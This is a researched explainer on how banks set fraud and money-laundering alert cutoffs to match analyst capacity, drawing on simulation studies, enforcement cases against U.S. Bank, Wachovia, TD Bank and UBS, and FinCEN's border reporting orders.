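Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the team has one inspection left. If only one more payment will arrive after the current one, its expected score is 0.5, so the team should inspect the current payment only if it scores above 0.5. If two more will arrive, the cutoff rises to 0.625 because the team has another chance at a high score. If no more will arrive, the team should inspect the current payment whatever its score, because an unused inspection is worth nothing. The cutoff is always the expected value of saving the inspection for later.

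Hassanzadeh and colleagues used S. Christian Albright's 1974 method, which applies the same idea to many inspections and a changing arrival rate. They tested it on the Vesta online payments that Wu also used, with about 3,200 transactions a day, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The moving cutoff caught a share of fraud within one percentage point of what a team could have caught by ranking the whole day's payments at midnight. The best fixed cutoff came within five points. The researchers assumed that inspectors never make mistakes and that an alert can't be held for later review.

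Shen and Kurshan trained software by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, to adjust the cutoff. Each hour, the software chose one of 11 cutoffs based on the hour, the money caught and missed so far, the last cutoff and how many of the day's 500 alerts it had used. It received a reward for catching fraud and a penalty for missing it, both weighted more heavily later in the day so that it wouldn't use up its alerts in the morning. It learned to set the cutoff high early in the day, lower during business hours and high again in the evening.

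The policy was trained on card payments from March to September 2016 and tested on payments from October to December. Its net savings (fraud caught minus fraud missed) were $334,158, about 5% more than the $317,247 saved by the best fixed cutoff. If every fraud counted as either caught or missed, the policy caught 76% of the fraudulent money and the fixed cutoff caught 75%. The gain is small, but a bank would have had to guess in advance which fixed cutoff would do best, and the best one changed several times between March and September.

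The test was also easier than a real bank's problem. The data had about 2,100 payments a day, so a limit of 500 alerts let the bank check nearly a quarter of them. The results also didn't account for bothering genuine customers. Shen and Kurshan report that when a bank sets a fixed cutoff too low, it can drop alerts amounting to well over 30% of its review capacity. A moving cutoff could help more in those periods than it did on average in their test.

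A cutoff can also depend on the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied social media, where Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Their method sends a post to a reviewer only if the review would prevent more harm than it would cause by delaying reviews of other posts. It estimates the harm from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting, so the cutoff rises as the queue grows. When the queue is short, reviewers also check posts that are less suspicious instead of sitting idle.

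They proved that when posts stay up 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on their method's excess loss rises tenfold, while the excess loss from relying only on software or only on people can rise a hundredfold.

### Giving each case to the right analyst

Analysts have different strengths, so a team can also make better decisions by choosing who reviews which case. Suppose one analyst judges 95% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones correctly, while a colleague judges 94% and 60% correctly, and each has time for one case. If the easy case arrives first and goes to the better analyst, the colleague gets the hard one, and the team expects 1.55 correct decisions. If the team assigns both cases together, it can give the hard one to the better analyst and the easy one to the colleague, which raises the expected total to 1.84.

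DeCCaF, the system by Alves and colleagues, makes this choice for a whole batch of alerts. A solver combines the fraud model's scores with estimates of each analyst's accuracy and searches for the assignment expected to produce the most correct decisions. If one type of error costs more than the other, the models give it more weight during training. The model of the analysts needs only one past verdict per case, which is what a bank normally has.

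The researchers tested DeCCaF on a million synthetic applications to open bank accounts, 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model first flagged suspicious applications. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier then each reviewed about a tenth of the alerts. In the table, one missed fraud has a cost of 1. The rival method gives each case to whichever reviewer with room left seems most likely to judge it correctly.

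| Genuine applications flagged | Cost of a miss relative to a wrong rejection | Random assignment | Rival method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 times | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 times | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 times | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 times | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 times | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 times | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The figures are costs per 100 alerts. DeCCaF was significantly better in five of the six settings and no better than random assignment in the other. When a miss cost 88 times as much as a wrong rejection, the software could not predict which analysts would be right. In the setting with more alerts, it still cut costs by 15%, probably because it chose well which cases to leave to the classifier.

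DeCCaF measures workload by the number of cases, so a five-minute review counts the same as a half-hour one. Alves and colleagues warn that an analyst who receives the hardest cases will look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and show whether an analyst's accuracy has changed.

### A simulated queue for instant payments

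*PixSim*, released in September 2026, combines these decisions with a deadline. It simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, which handled about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025. A transfer settles in seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse it. Victims can ask for their money back, but criminals forward it so quickly that the recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims in 2025. In one real case, a gang moved R$863,000 from five victims through four layers of accounts in less than five hours.

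The bank can let a transfer pass, block it, or hold it for an analyst for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. In the simulation, a held transfer settles if no analyst has decided in time. The researchers compared four rules on 1.08 million simulated accounts, with about 1,900 frauds in each 20-day test:

- let every transfer pass;
- hold transfers above a fixed cutoff, up to an hourly limit;
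- hold transfers above a fixed cutoff and block those above a higher one;
- hold transfers above a cutoff that rises as the queue gets longer.

They set the fixed cutoff so that its alerts would keep five analysts busy, and gave the standard team six. The table shows the share of victims' money lost for good:

| Rule | Six analysts | Three analysts | Six analysts, spread evenly over the day |
|---|---|---|---|
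| Pass everything | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| Fixed cutoff with hourly limit | 41% | 53% | 43% |
| Fixed cutoff with blocking | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Cutoff that rises with the queue | 22% | 31% | 27% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule with blocking did best because it stopped the most suspicious transfers without using analyst time. With three analysts, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the queue-aware rule. However, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired without a decision, compared with 12% under the queue-aware rule, which raised fewer alerts when the team fell behind.

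Three analysts should have been able to finish about 60% of the work, so it is surprising that so many alerts expired. PixSim's analysts take the oldest alert first. When the queue is long, they probably often waste time on alerts that expire before they can finish reviewing them.

Only the fixed rule could block transfers automatically, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a moving cutoff. With both team sizes, the queue-aware rule clearly beat the fixed cutoff with an hourly limit, which also couldn't block transfers automatically. A rule that blocked the most suspicious transfers and responded to the queue might do better than any of the four, but the researchers didn't test one.

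The losses also depend on every bank using the same rule. A bank can stop the victim's transfer, or another bank can later hold the money when a mule tries to forward it. With three analysts, the queue-aware rule stopped 40% of the money at the victim's own transfer, compared with 24% for the fixed rule with blocking. The fixed rule made up the difference at later banks. For a bank that adopts one of these rules alone, the share stopped at the victim's own transfer is therefore more relevant, and it favors the queue-aware rule.

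The researchers also looked for the team size at which the better rule changes. With five analysts, the fixed rule with blocking was still ahead. With four, the queue-aware rule won in the first ten simulated runs. The researchers then chose a test in advance and ran ten more, which did not confirm the result. More staff clearly favors the fixed rule, but the simulation doesn't establish exactly how many analysts it takes for that rule to become the better one.

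Changing the shifts helped about as much as hiring, and a bank could do it without a better model or more staff time. When the six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. Scheduling the same hours to match when payments arrive cut this to 2% and reduced losses from 27% to 12%.

### What happens when the scores are poor

PixSim's main results use a scoring model that is probably better than a real bank's. The researchers therefore added random noise to the scores and measured their quality by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. At an AUC of 0.82, victims lost 57% of their money under the fixed rule with blocking, compared with 78% when the bank let everything pass.

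The queue-aware rule failed suddenly at an AUC of 0.87. Its cutoff could not rise above 0.999, and noise had pushed so many scores past that level that the rule kept raising alerts however long the queue became. About 99% of these alerts expired. A version that held a shrinking share of each hour's highest scores, with no limit on the cutoff, lost 41% of the money at the same AUC, compared with 75% for the original rule. But that version did worse with good scores, and it also failed when the AUC fell to 0.70.

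At that level, automatic blocking did far more harm than good. So many payments had the maximum score that the system blocked about 423,000 genuine ones in 20 days. The researchers assumed that each wrong refusal cost R$50 plus 2% of the payment. On that assumption, fraud losses and wrong refusals together cost 7.8 times the total amount at risk from fraud. No rule with an AUC of 0.70 did clearly better than letting every payment through once the harm to genuine customers was included.

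AUC can also be misleading on its own. When the scoring model had no information about the receiving account's past payments, its AUC was higher (0.99 instead of 0.94), but every rule lost more money. The fixed rule with blocking alerted on or blocked only 43% of victims' money at the first transfer, compared with 88% when the model had that information. AUC covers millions of payments that nobody would review, but the rules depend on the few with the highest scores.

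Even with a good model, a sudden rise in fraud could overwhelm investigators. When the researchers raised the fraud rate fivefold and kept the team and rules the same, each rule stopped only 9% to 16% of victims' money at the first transfer.

The researchers give other reasons for caution besides the assumed review times and accuracy. Simulated mules do little except receive and forward money, which may make them easier to spot than real ones. The simulation also covers only frauds like those in accepted claims, so it leaves out victims who never report a loss. The researchers fitted it to the 2025 recovery rate, which it matched closely, but it predicted a rate of 11.4% for February to April 2026, when the actual rate was 14.2%. Its loss figures are therefore less reliable than its account of how queues and expiring alerts can change which rule works best.

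### When the hold runs out

A hold window limits how long a queue can usefully be. With the review times PixSim assumes, six analysts finish about 25 alerts in half an hour, so a payment that joins behind more than 25 others will usually settle before anyone has decided on it. Holding that payment only delays a customer who is probably genuine. A longer window, such as the UK's four business days, gives analysts time to catch up after a rush, but it can't help a team that always receives more alerts than it can finish.

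The bank also has to decide what happens to payments that nobody reviews before the deadline. If it lets them settle, a thief can try to fill the queue with harmless alerts so that a fraudulent payment goes through unreviewed. If it refuses them, many genuine customers will have payments refused because the team was busy.

PixSim's figures suggest that neither default, refusing or releasing unreviewed payments, is right for every alert. The average fraud in accepted claims is R$1,975, of which about R$1,550 could not be recovered if the payment settled. Wrongly refusing a genuine payment of the same size costs about R$90 under the researchers' assumptions. Refusal is therefore cheaper when the chance of fraud is above about 5.5%. About 6.3% of the fixed rule's alerts were fraudulent, so the two defaults cost nearly the same on average. A bank could do better by using the score again at the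 deadline, refusing the most suspicious payments and releasing the rest.

In sanctions screening, a bank can't release a possible match just because time has run out, since it would be liable if the match were genuine, so a shortage of analysts makes customers wait longer. A money-laundering alert usually concerns payments that have already gone through, so a backlog delays the report to the authorities and gives the customer more time to move money.

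## What happened when banks cut alerts to fit their staff?

A bank with more money-laundering alerts than its investigators can review can hire more people, let a queue build up, or set its software to raise fewer alerts. U.S. Bank, one of the largest in the country, did the last of these for at least five years, until 2014.

### U.S. Bank

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes the bank's monitoring software as having two parts. One part scored how unusual each transaction was, added up the scores for each account and raised monthly alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. The other ran 22 scenarios, which the bank called queries.

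On the vendor's advice, the bank set the scoring part to raise a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of an alert for every account above a set risk level. An account with a high score could therefore escape review if enough other accounts scored higher. The bank cut the monthly number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though it was growing. It also capped the six queries that raised the most alerts.

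Another rule stopped the queries from raising a new alert on any account with one in the past 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a limited review in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 worthwhile alerts from just three queries.

U.S. Bank had tested samples from just below the caps since 2007, and the results gave it evidence that the caps were hiding suspicious activity. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). By comparison, banks in the Bank Policy Institute's later survey filed about one SAR for every 25 alerts. At the 50% rate, if each review cost $50, U.S. Bank was declining to spend about $100 for each additional SAR.

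Some employees wanted to lower the cutoffs, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer investigators. The bank had about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. Its anti-money-laundering officer had warned in 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin," and the OCC had warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. Even so, the outgoing managers discouraged their successors from removing the caps or disclosing them to the OCC.

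The bank later re-examined past transactions, mostly in six-month periods. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs covering about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the SARs, covering $318 million, to suppressed alerts, although 541 of those came from a review of activity in 2015 and 2016, after the caps had ended. The other 593 late SARs concerned high-risk customers and money transfers that the bank had not monitored properly.

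Only about 9% of the look-back alerts led to a SAR, compared with 50% in the earlier tests. The tests sampled cases immediately below the caps, where reportable activity should be most common, while the look-back went further below the caps and also covered other failures. Neither figure is an unbiased measure of laundering. The bank filed the late SARs under an order from the OCC, which gave it a strong reason to report doubtful cases.

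The query caps may also have done more harm than the scoring system's cap, because the alerts they hid seem to have been much more likely to lead to SARs. A consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs if it had kept the scoring system's limit at 1,000 alerts a month, instead of 500, from April 2006 to December 2008. That would have required up to 16,500 extra reviews, or about 29 per SAR, close to the average in the industry survey.

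In February 2018, FinCEN fined the bank $185 million, the OCC fined it $75 million, and its parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to settle criminal charges. Some payments counted towards more than one of these amounts. Bethencourt, in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*, puts the total at more than $613 million.

In March 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. FinCEN said two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate. It acknowledged that he had obtained funding to replace the monitoring system, but considered this insufficient. Bethencourt notes that FinCEN did not say who had decided to end the tests.

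The reviews would have cost far less than the penalties. Even at $150 each, the highest figure the industry survey supports, reviewing the 24,179 look-back alerts would have cost about $3.6 million. If five years of full coverage had cost ten times as much, or about $36 million, a bank facing a possible $613 million penalty would expect to save money by capping alerts only if it thought the chance of being penalized was below about 6%. The comparison is rough because the look-back and the penalties also covered other failures.

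### Similar failures at Wachovia, TD Bank and UBS

Wachovia had already paid a civil penalty for a similar practice. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) describes how the bank kept adjusting its system to raise about 300 alerts a month on the foreign banks that held accounts with it. When Wachovia removed the limits in April 2009, the monthly number varied and sometimes exceeded 500.

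Those counts understate the work, because an average alert covered 1,400 transactions. Three hundred alerts could contain 420,000 transactions. The unit responsible had started in 2005 with as few as three people. Wachovia later filed more than 4,200 SARs on over $8 billion that had passed through the accounts of 13 Mexican currency exchange firms. It paid $160 million in penalties and forfeitures. According to Bethencourt, LaFontaine and the staff at U.S. Bank did not think the Wachovia case called for changes at U.S. Bank.

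TD Bank limited its alerts without setting a fixed number. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) quotes two senior managers' self-assessments, which listed running the program "within a flat cost paradigm" as an accomplishment. When the bank reviewed its monitoring of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would have no impact or would reduce false positives. Staff could therefore remove countries from the list but not add any.

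The bank also excluded whole types of payment from monitoring. It did not monitor 98% of domestic ACH transactions, the electronic transfers that carry wages and bill payments between US banks. A 2012 employee proposal to monitor them reached a senior manager but went no higher. Across ACH, checks and certain other transfers, over 80% of activity went unmonitored.

Some existing cutoffs could hardly ever raise an alert. TD Bank monitored Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, with scenarios designed for wire transfers. One required incoming transfers totaling at least $10,000 within five business days. Zelle limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender could reach the cutoff only by sending the full 30-day limit within those five days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these scenarios. FinCEN assessed a record $1.3 billion penalty and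 imposed a monitor for four years.

At UBS Financial Services, a US brokerage firm, the main problem was that data never reached the monitoring system. Before accepting a $14.5 million penalty in December 2018, the firm told FinCEN that it expected to have a new system for monitoring foreign-currency wires by mid-2019. Within weeks of the penalty it knew it would miss that date, but it did not tell FinCEN. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the new system started only in March 2021, with an incomplete data feed. In a one-month sample, more than 5% of the wires were missing and about 12% lacked some information about the other party.

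When one team at UBS changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD," the monitoring system stopped receiving those wires, and nobody noticed. UBS had no queue to collect transactions that the system could not process. Its monthly performance reports showed no problems because nobody had traced the data back to their source. In all, UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wires worth over $10.5 billion. FinCEN fined UBS $125 million on August 3, 2026, according to OCCRP's *US Fines UBS Record $125M for 'Willful' Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2026). FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, fined the firm another $20 million.

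The table gives examples of how alerts or transactions escaped review at each firm:

| Firm | Capped alerts | Missing coverage | Bad data | Unworked alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | Fixed monthly number; six capped queries | Money transfers by people without accounts | Risk ratings that ignored citizenship and occupation | Fewer than 100 reviews for over 57,000 customers with wire alerts |
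| Wachovia | About 300 a month on foreign banks | Six million checks deposited as images | Gaps and errors in customer files | About 5,000 cash alerts closed without referral |
| TD Bank | Changes refused if they would add alerts | 98% of domestic ACH transactions | Foreign wires coded as domestic | Over 70,000 in the 2018 backlog |
| UBS | No fixed cap described | Wires left out of the data feed | Missing details about the other party | Backlogs after infrequent manual reports |

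More investigators could have cleared TD Bank's backlog, but UBS's missing wires never entered its monitoring system, so they were never scored or queued for review. Adding investigators or testing just below the cutoff would not have found them. UBS needed to compare the payments it had sent and received with those in the system.

### What did the regulators punish?

FinCEN penalized the firms for inadequate programs and for failing to report suspicious activity, not for missing a single launderer. It had to show that they acted willfully, which in these civil cases includes reckless disregard and deliberately avoiding the facts. This is a higher bar than the strict liability that applies to sanctions violations. Each penalty covered several failures, so nobody can tell how much of U.S. Bank's penalty was for its alert caps.

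No firm in these four cases was punished for a cutoff that had passed a sound test and that it had documented reasons for. Wachovia kept little record of whether its number of alerts suited its risks, and it did not explain its cutoffs. TD Bank's early testing focused on reducing false positives, and a 2020 audit found that half of its required scenario reviews had been outstanding for three years. An internal UBS presentation in January 2019 described the manual report then in use as "still not effective."

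U.S. Bank tested its cutoffs but kept them after the tests went badly. Every six months, the manager responsible for the software also wrote a review that looked like validation and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that signing did not mean validating anything. The OCC had already told the bank that its validation was not independent.

These cases do not prove that a tested cutoff is safe from penalties. Regulators can object privately before taking public action, as the OCC did at U.S. Bank, so a dispute over a well-documented cutoff may never become public. A bank whose caps did little harm is also unlikely to appear in an enforcement case, so these cases can't show how often caps cause serious misses.

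These accounts also mainly give the government's version of events. Wachovia neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings, and TD Bank admitted only the facts in its criminal plea agreements. U.S. Bank admitted certain facts in its settlement, and UBS admitted the facts in its order. The two government accounts of the U.S. Bank case, dated the same day, differ on details. FinCEN gives an average SAR rate of 50% in the tests, while the Justice Department says the rates averaged between 30% and 80%.

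The number of late reports also depends on who reviews the missed transactions. For about two years, an error in UBS's spreadsheet code undercounted the value of customers' wires, so hundreds of transactions raised no alert. UBS later reviewed them and filed no SARs. FinCEN blamed the lack of SARs on poor investigation, citing a customer whose owner was under investigation for money laundering.

### Ranking alerts and hiding the rest

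U.S. Bank's scoring system ranked accounts by risk, and the 500 accounts with the highest scores each month generated alerts. This was much like the ranked list that makes the best use of a team's limited time, except that the cap prevented the account ranked 501st from generating an alert, however high its score.

Suppose 2,000 accounts score above a cutoff based on risk and investigators can review 500. If the bank ranks all 2,000 alerts, investigators review the top 500 and leave 1,500 open. Managers can see the shortage, sample the unreviewed alerts and decide whether to hire. If the bank instead caps alerts at 500, investigators review the same accounts, but the bank's records show that they have finished every alert. The other 1,500 accounts don't appear as a backlog, and the bank has no record of why nobody reviewed them.

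The legal record partly supports this distinction. The Justice Department contrasted U.S. Bank's fixed number of alerts with a cutoff that raises an alert for every account at or above a certain level of risk. The authorities did not object to reviewing the riskiest alerts first in any of the four cases. FFIEC says staffing should take account of a bank's risks and transaction volume, so a growing queue of risky alerts is a reason to add staff.

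But a bank that keeps the remaining alerts visible must still review them. TD Bank's managers received regular reports showing the backlog in red, and FinCEN still penalized the bank for filing more than 6,000 SARs late while its backlogs lasted. Clearing a queue too quickly can also leave suspicious activity undetected. Wachovia closed about 5,000 cash alerts, and when reviewers re-examined 100 of them, 85 showed signs of suspicious activity.

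New York's 2015 draft rule would have barred firms from changing their transaction monitoring on the grounds that they lacked "the resources to review the number of alerts generated," as quoted in Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Proposes New AML Sanctions Programs* (2015). The final rule dropped this ban, according to Skadden's *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016). It still required firms to analyze their scenarios and cutoffs continually, as WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016) explains.

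The federal examiners' manual also leaves banks some room to consider staffing, since it says only that they should not tailor alert volumes "solely" to existing staff. A bank short of investigators may therefore be able to justify a higher cutoff if its tests show that the cases it would no longer review are rarely reportable. U.S. Bank's tests had shown that such cases were often reportable.

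## What happens below the cutoff, where nobody looks?

U.S. Bank found suspicious activity by testing cases just below its caps. Testing just below a cutoff can't find bad events that score far below it, and a system that learns from its own alerts may keep giving those events low scores.

### Learning only from alerts

Suppose a million card payments include 200 frauds. In 100 of them, thieves buy electronics abroad. In the other 100, they make small purchases at shops the cardholder already uses. The bank's model scores 80 of the foreign purchases above the cutoff and none of the small ones. Investigators confirm the 80 frauds, and the bank retrains the model on their verdicts. The new model might catch 90 of the foreign purchases, but its training data contain no examples of small-purchase fraud. That type of fraud could double without changing the number of alerts or their precision.

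Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the bank learns the truth only about events its own system selected. Customer disputes partly solve it in card fraud. If cardholders dispute all 20 missed foreign purchases and half of the small ones, the bank's records will show 150 frauds. The bank will then believe it caught 53% of fraud (80 of 150), when it really caught 40%. The 50 undisputed small purchases also enter the training data as genuine. A model that learned perfectly from these records would give small purchases of this kind half their true probability of fraud.

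Investigators sometimes find low-scoring frauds by accident when they check the other recent payments on a stolen card. But this helps only if a thief uses the same card for both high-scoring and low-scoring frauds.

Money laundering produces no customer disputes to reveal what the alerts missed, so a laundering method that never raises an alert can stay out of the bank's records for years unless an employee or the police notice it.

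### Quick labels and late labels

A card-fraud team gets a few labels quickly and the rest late. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested whether a model should treat the two kinds differently. Their larger dataset covered 54.8 million online payments from August 2014 to May 2015, about 185,000 a day, and 0.24% of the payments were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week later.

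If a bank pools all its labels, the late ones far outnumber the investigators' verdicts. The researchers therefore trained one model on 15 days of verdicts and another on eight days of late labels, and averaged their scores. They also tested an ideal model that had the correct label for every payment in the past week, which no bank could have.

| Training data | Alerts that were fraud | Checked cards with fraud | AUC |
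|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and late labels, separate models | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Verdicts only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Verdicts and late labels, pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |
| All recent labels (ideal) | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |

Separate training raised the number of fraudulent cards found each day from about 25 to 37 with the same number of checks. It even beat the ideal model, probably because the verdicts cover the most suspicious payments, which a model must tell apart to choose 100 cards.

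The model trained only on verdicts had the lowest AUC. It was good at choosing among suspicious payments but poor at ranking the rest. The test also treats unnoticed frauds as genuine payments, so it can't show whether any of the models would have found them.

A standard statistical correction made matters worse. It gives each training example the weight

w = P(checked) / P(checked | this payment's features and label).

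If investigators check 1 in 1,000 payments overall, a payment they were certain to check gets a weight of 0.001, while one they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking gets a weight of 1. This weighting restores the balance of ordinary traffic but reduces the influence of the payments most likely to be fraud. The precision of the verdict-only model fell from 73% to 68% in the larger dataset and from 73% to 59% in a smaller one from 2013. The correction worked when the researchers chose training examples at random from payments above €500, because selection then didn't depend on how suspicious a payment looked.

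Weighting also can't help with a type of fraud that investigators never check, because there are no labeled examples to weight more heavily. The bank would have to ask investigators to label some payments just because the labels would be informative, a method called active learning. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore such requests, because each payment labeled this way would take the place of a riskier one. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless builds active learning into a system with the same two kinds of model.

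### Payments that never went through

A blocked payment provides even less evidence, because no money leaves the account and the cardholder has nothing to dispute. A genuine customer may complain, but may also use another card. If the bank counts every blocked payment as fraud, it trains its model on data that treats every past block as correct.

This also undermines newer methods designed to keep losses below a chosen limit. Conformal risk control, for example, uses past labeled cases to set a cutoff that keeps an average loss, such as the share of fraud missed, within that limit. It assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable. *PixSim* points out that blocking payments breaks this assumption, because the bank never learns whether the blocked payments were fraudulent. The simulator records whether every payment was fraudulent, including blocked ones, so researchers can use it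 to check whether losses still stay within the limit.

A real bank could instead release a random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. Suppose it flags 50,000 payments a month for blocking and releases 1% of them. If cardholders dispute 100 of the 500 released payments, about 20% of the flagged payments are fraud, and the bank is turning away roughly 40,000 genuine payments a month. If the average fraud is $500, the test costs $50,000. Releasing only small payments would be cheaper, but the result would apply only to small payments.

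### Staying just under $10,000

Blind spots can persist even if criminals don't exploit them. When a cutoff is published, criminals also know how to avoid it. The best-known example is the $10,000 threshold for US cash reports. Splitting cash transactions to stay under it, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money came from a legal source.

GAO describes two forms of structuring. A customer may deposit less than $10,000 on each of several days, or make several smaller transactions, perhaps at different branches, within one day or over a longer period. The first form avoids the cash report because banks don't have to add up deposits from different business days, but it is still illegal if the customer intended to avoid the report.

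The most direct evidence of structuring would be bunching, an unusually large number of deposits just below $10,000 compared with the number just above. Even bunching would need careful interpretation, because people like round numbers and a deposit of exactly $10,000 doesn't require a report. Suspicious activity reports are less direct evidence. By FinCEN's count, banks filed 278,358 reports in 2018 that potentially involved structuring, 28% of their total. The count shows that banks often see the pattern, but it doesn't measure how common structuring is, because banks look for it specifically, some of the customers may have had innocent reasons, and one person can be the subject of several reports.

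### What happened when the line moved near the Mexican border

In 1988, Congress responded to structuring by allowing the Treasury to require reports below $10,000 in chosen areas for a limited time. On March 14, 2025, FinCEN used this power to lower the reporting cutoff to $200 for money services businesses, such as shops that cash checks and transfer money, in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California.

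The law presumes that such orders are secret. When the Treasury wrote its rules for them in 1989, it explained that criminals who learned where the extra reports applied would move to another branch. FinCEN published the 2025 order anyway, and some of the ZIP codes it covered were surrounded by uncovered ones.

The Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026) describes how an order requiring reports on smaller cash transactions in certain ZIP codes affected a small shop in San Diego. The shop had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, but under the order at least 99% of its transactions required a report. During the week the order applied to it, the shop lost 50% to 60% of the customers to whom the owner explained the rule. Some said they would go to shops in uncovered ZIP codes, one of which was five minutes away by car.

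The shop estimated that the reports would take 14 to 17 hours a day, at about 25 minutes each. At its usual volume of at least 2,200 transactions a month, they would take about 30 hours a day, so the estimate may already allow for lost customers. According to Reason (2025), Valuta, a firm in Texas, filed more than 53 reports a day, and its owner estimated that each took about 20 minutes. That is nearly 18 hours of work a day.

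These accounts come from businesses that were suing the government, but they show how easily customers can avoid a local cutoff. If people with nothing to hide will go to another shop to avoid a form, launderers have a much stronger reason to do so. The accounts don't show how many launderers did.

FinCEN raised the border cutoff to $1,000 in September 2025. The order it issued in March 2026 covered parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The next order dropped Arizona and California and covered only specific ZIP codes in New Mexico and Texas, as Morrison Foerster explains. That order runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027.

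Courts in California and Texas had meanwhile barred FinCEN from enforcing the 2025 order against certain businesses. The Ninth Circuit upheld the California injunction 2–1 in July 2026, finding that FinCEN had probably needed to consult the public first and had failed to consider the cost to businesses. The government's appeal in the Texas case was still pending on September 1, according to *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) by The Identity Project, a campaign group.

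It is unclear whether the lower cutoff caught more criminals. FinCEN said the September 2026 order would help investigators develop leads on drug cartels, but gave no figures on what earlier reports had revealed. In December 2025, FinCEN announced an operation against more than 100 money services businesses near the border, which led to six notices of investigation. It had reviewed more than a million cash reports and 87,000 suspicious activity reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN targets money services businesses along southwest U.S. border* (2025). Many of the cash reports probably concerned transactions above $10,000, so the operation isn't a test of the lower cutoff.

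FinCEN seems to expect people to adapt to the new $1,000 cutoff. Its *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) encourages businesses to report transactions that customers arrange to stay below that amount.

### What raising the line would change

Elsewhere, the pressure is to raise the lines. The $10,000 limit dates from the early 1970s, and keeping up with inflation would have taken it to $61,276 by 2018. Besides the effect of doubling the limits, mentioned earlier, FinCEN estimated for GAO how many fewer cash reports banks would have filed that year with larger increases:

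| Change | Fewer reports |
|---|---|
| Cash reports from $10,000 to $20,000 | 65% |
| Cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000 | 81% |
| Cash reports from $10,000 to $61,276 | 94% |
| Suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000 | 21% |

Banks filed nearly 14 million cash reports in 2018, so doubling the limit would have removed about 9 million. Suspicious activity reports would fall by a smaller share, perhaps less than 21%, because banks may still report smaller amounts. In 2018, they filed over 44,000 suspicious activity reports for amounts below the existing $5,000 limit.

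Raising the reporting limits would save banks a modest amount. At the 11 banks GAO studied, cash reports made up an average of 3% of the direct cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. If that cost fell by 65%, the banks would save about 2% of the total. Suspicious activity reports made up 25%, but three of the six industry groups GAO interviewed didn't expect a higher limit to save much, since banks would still have to monitor and investigate.

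The estimates also appear to assume that customers would keep making the same transactions. With a $20,000 line, a launderer with $90,000 in cash could avoid cash reports with five deposits instead of ten. With a $1,000 line, the launderer would need at least 90 deposits, which might attract attention. Law enforcement officials told GAO that a higher line would make it easier to launder larger sums. But some people who now split a $15,000 deposit would no longer need to, so banks might file fewer reports on structuring.

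In September 2026, the Treasury was considering whether to raise limits and take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that in November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to require records of some cross-border transfers above $250. The threshold for those records remains $3,000.

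### Secret and varying cutoffs

Banks can keep their own cutoffs secret, but secrecy works poorly when a criminal can see the result of each attempt. Suppose a bank blocks payments above a hidden limit somewhere between $0 and $1,000. A thief with several stolen cards can try $500, then $250 or $750 depending on the result, and so on. Seven attempts narrow the limit to a range of less than $8.

A money launderer learns less, because the bank usually lets the deposit through and is not allowed to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. The bank can still give an alert away by asking where the money came from. A rule like the border order is hardest to keep secret, because a shop has to ask customers for identification and explain why.

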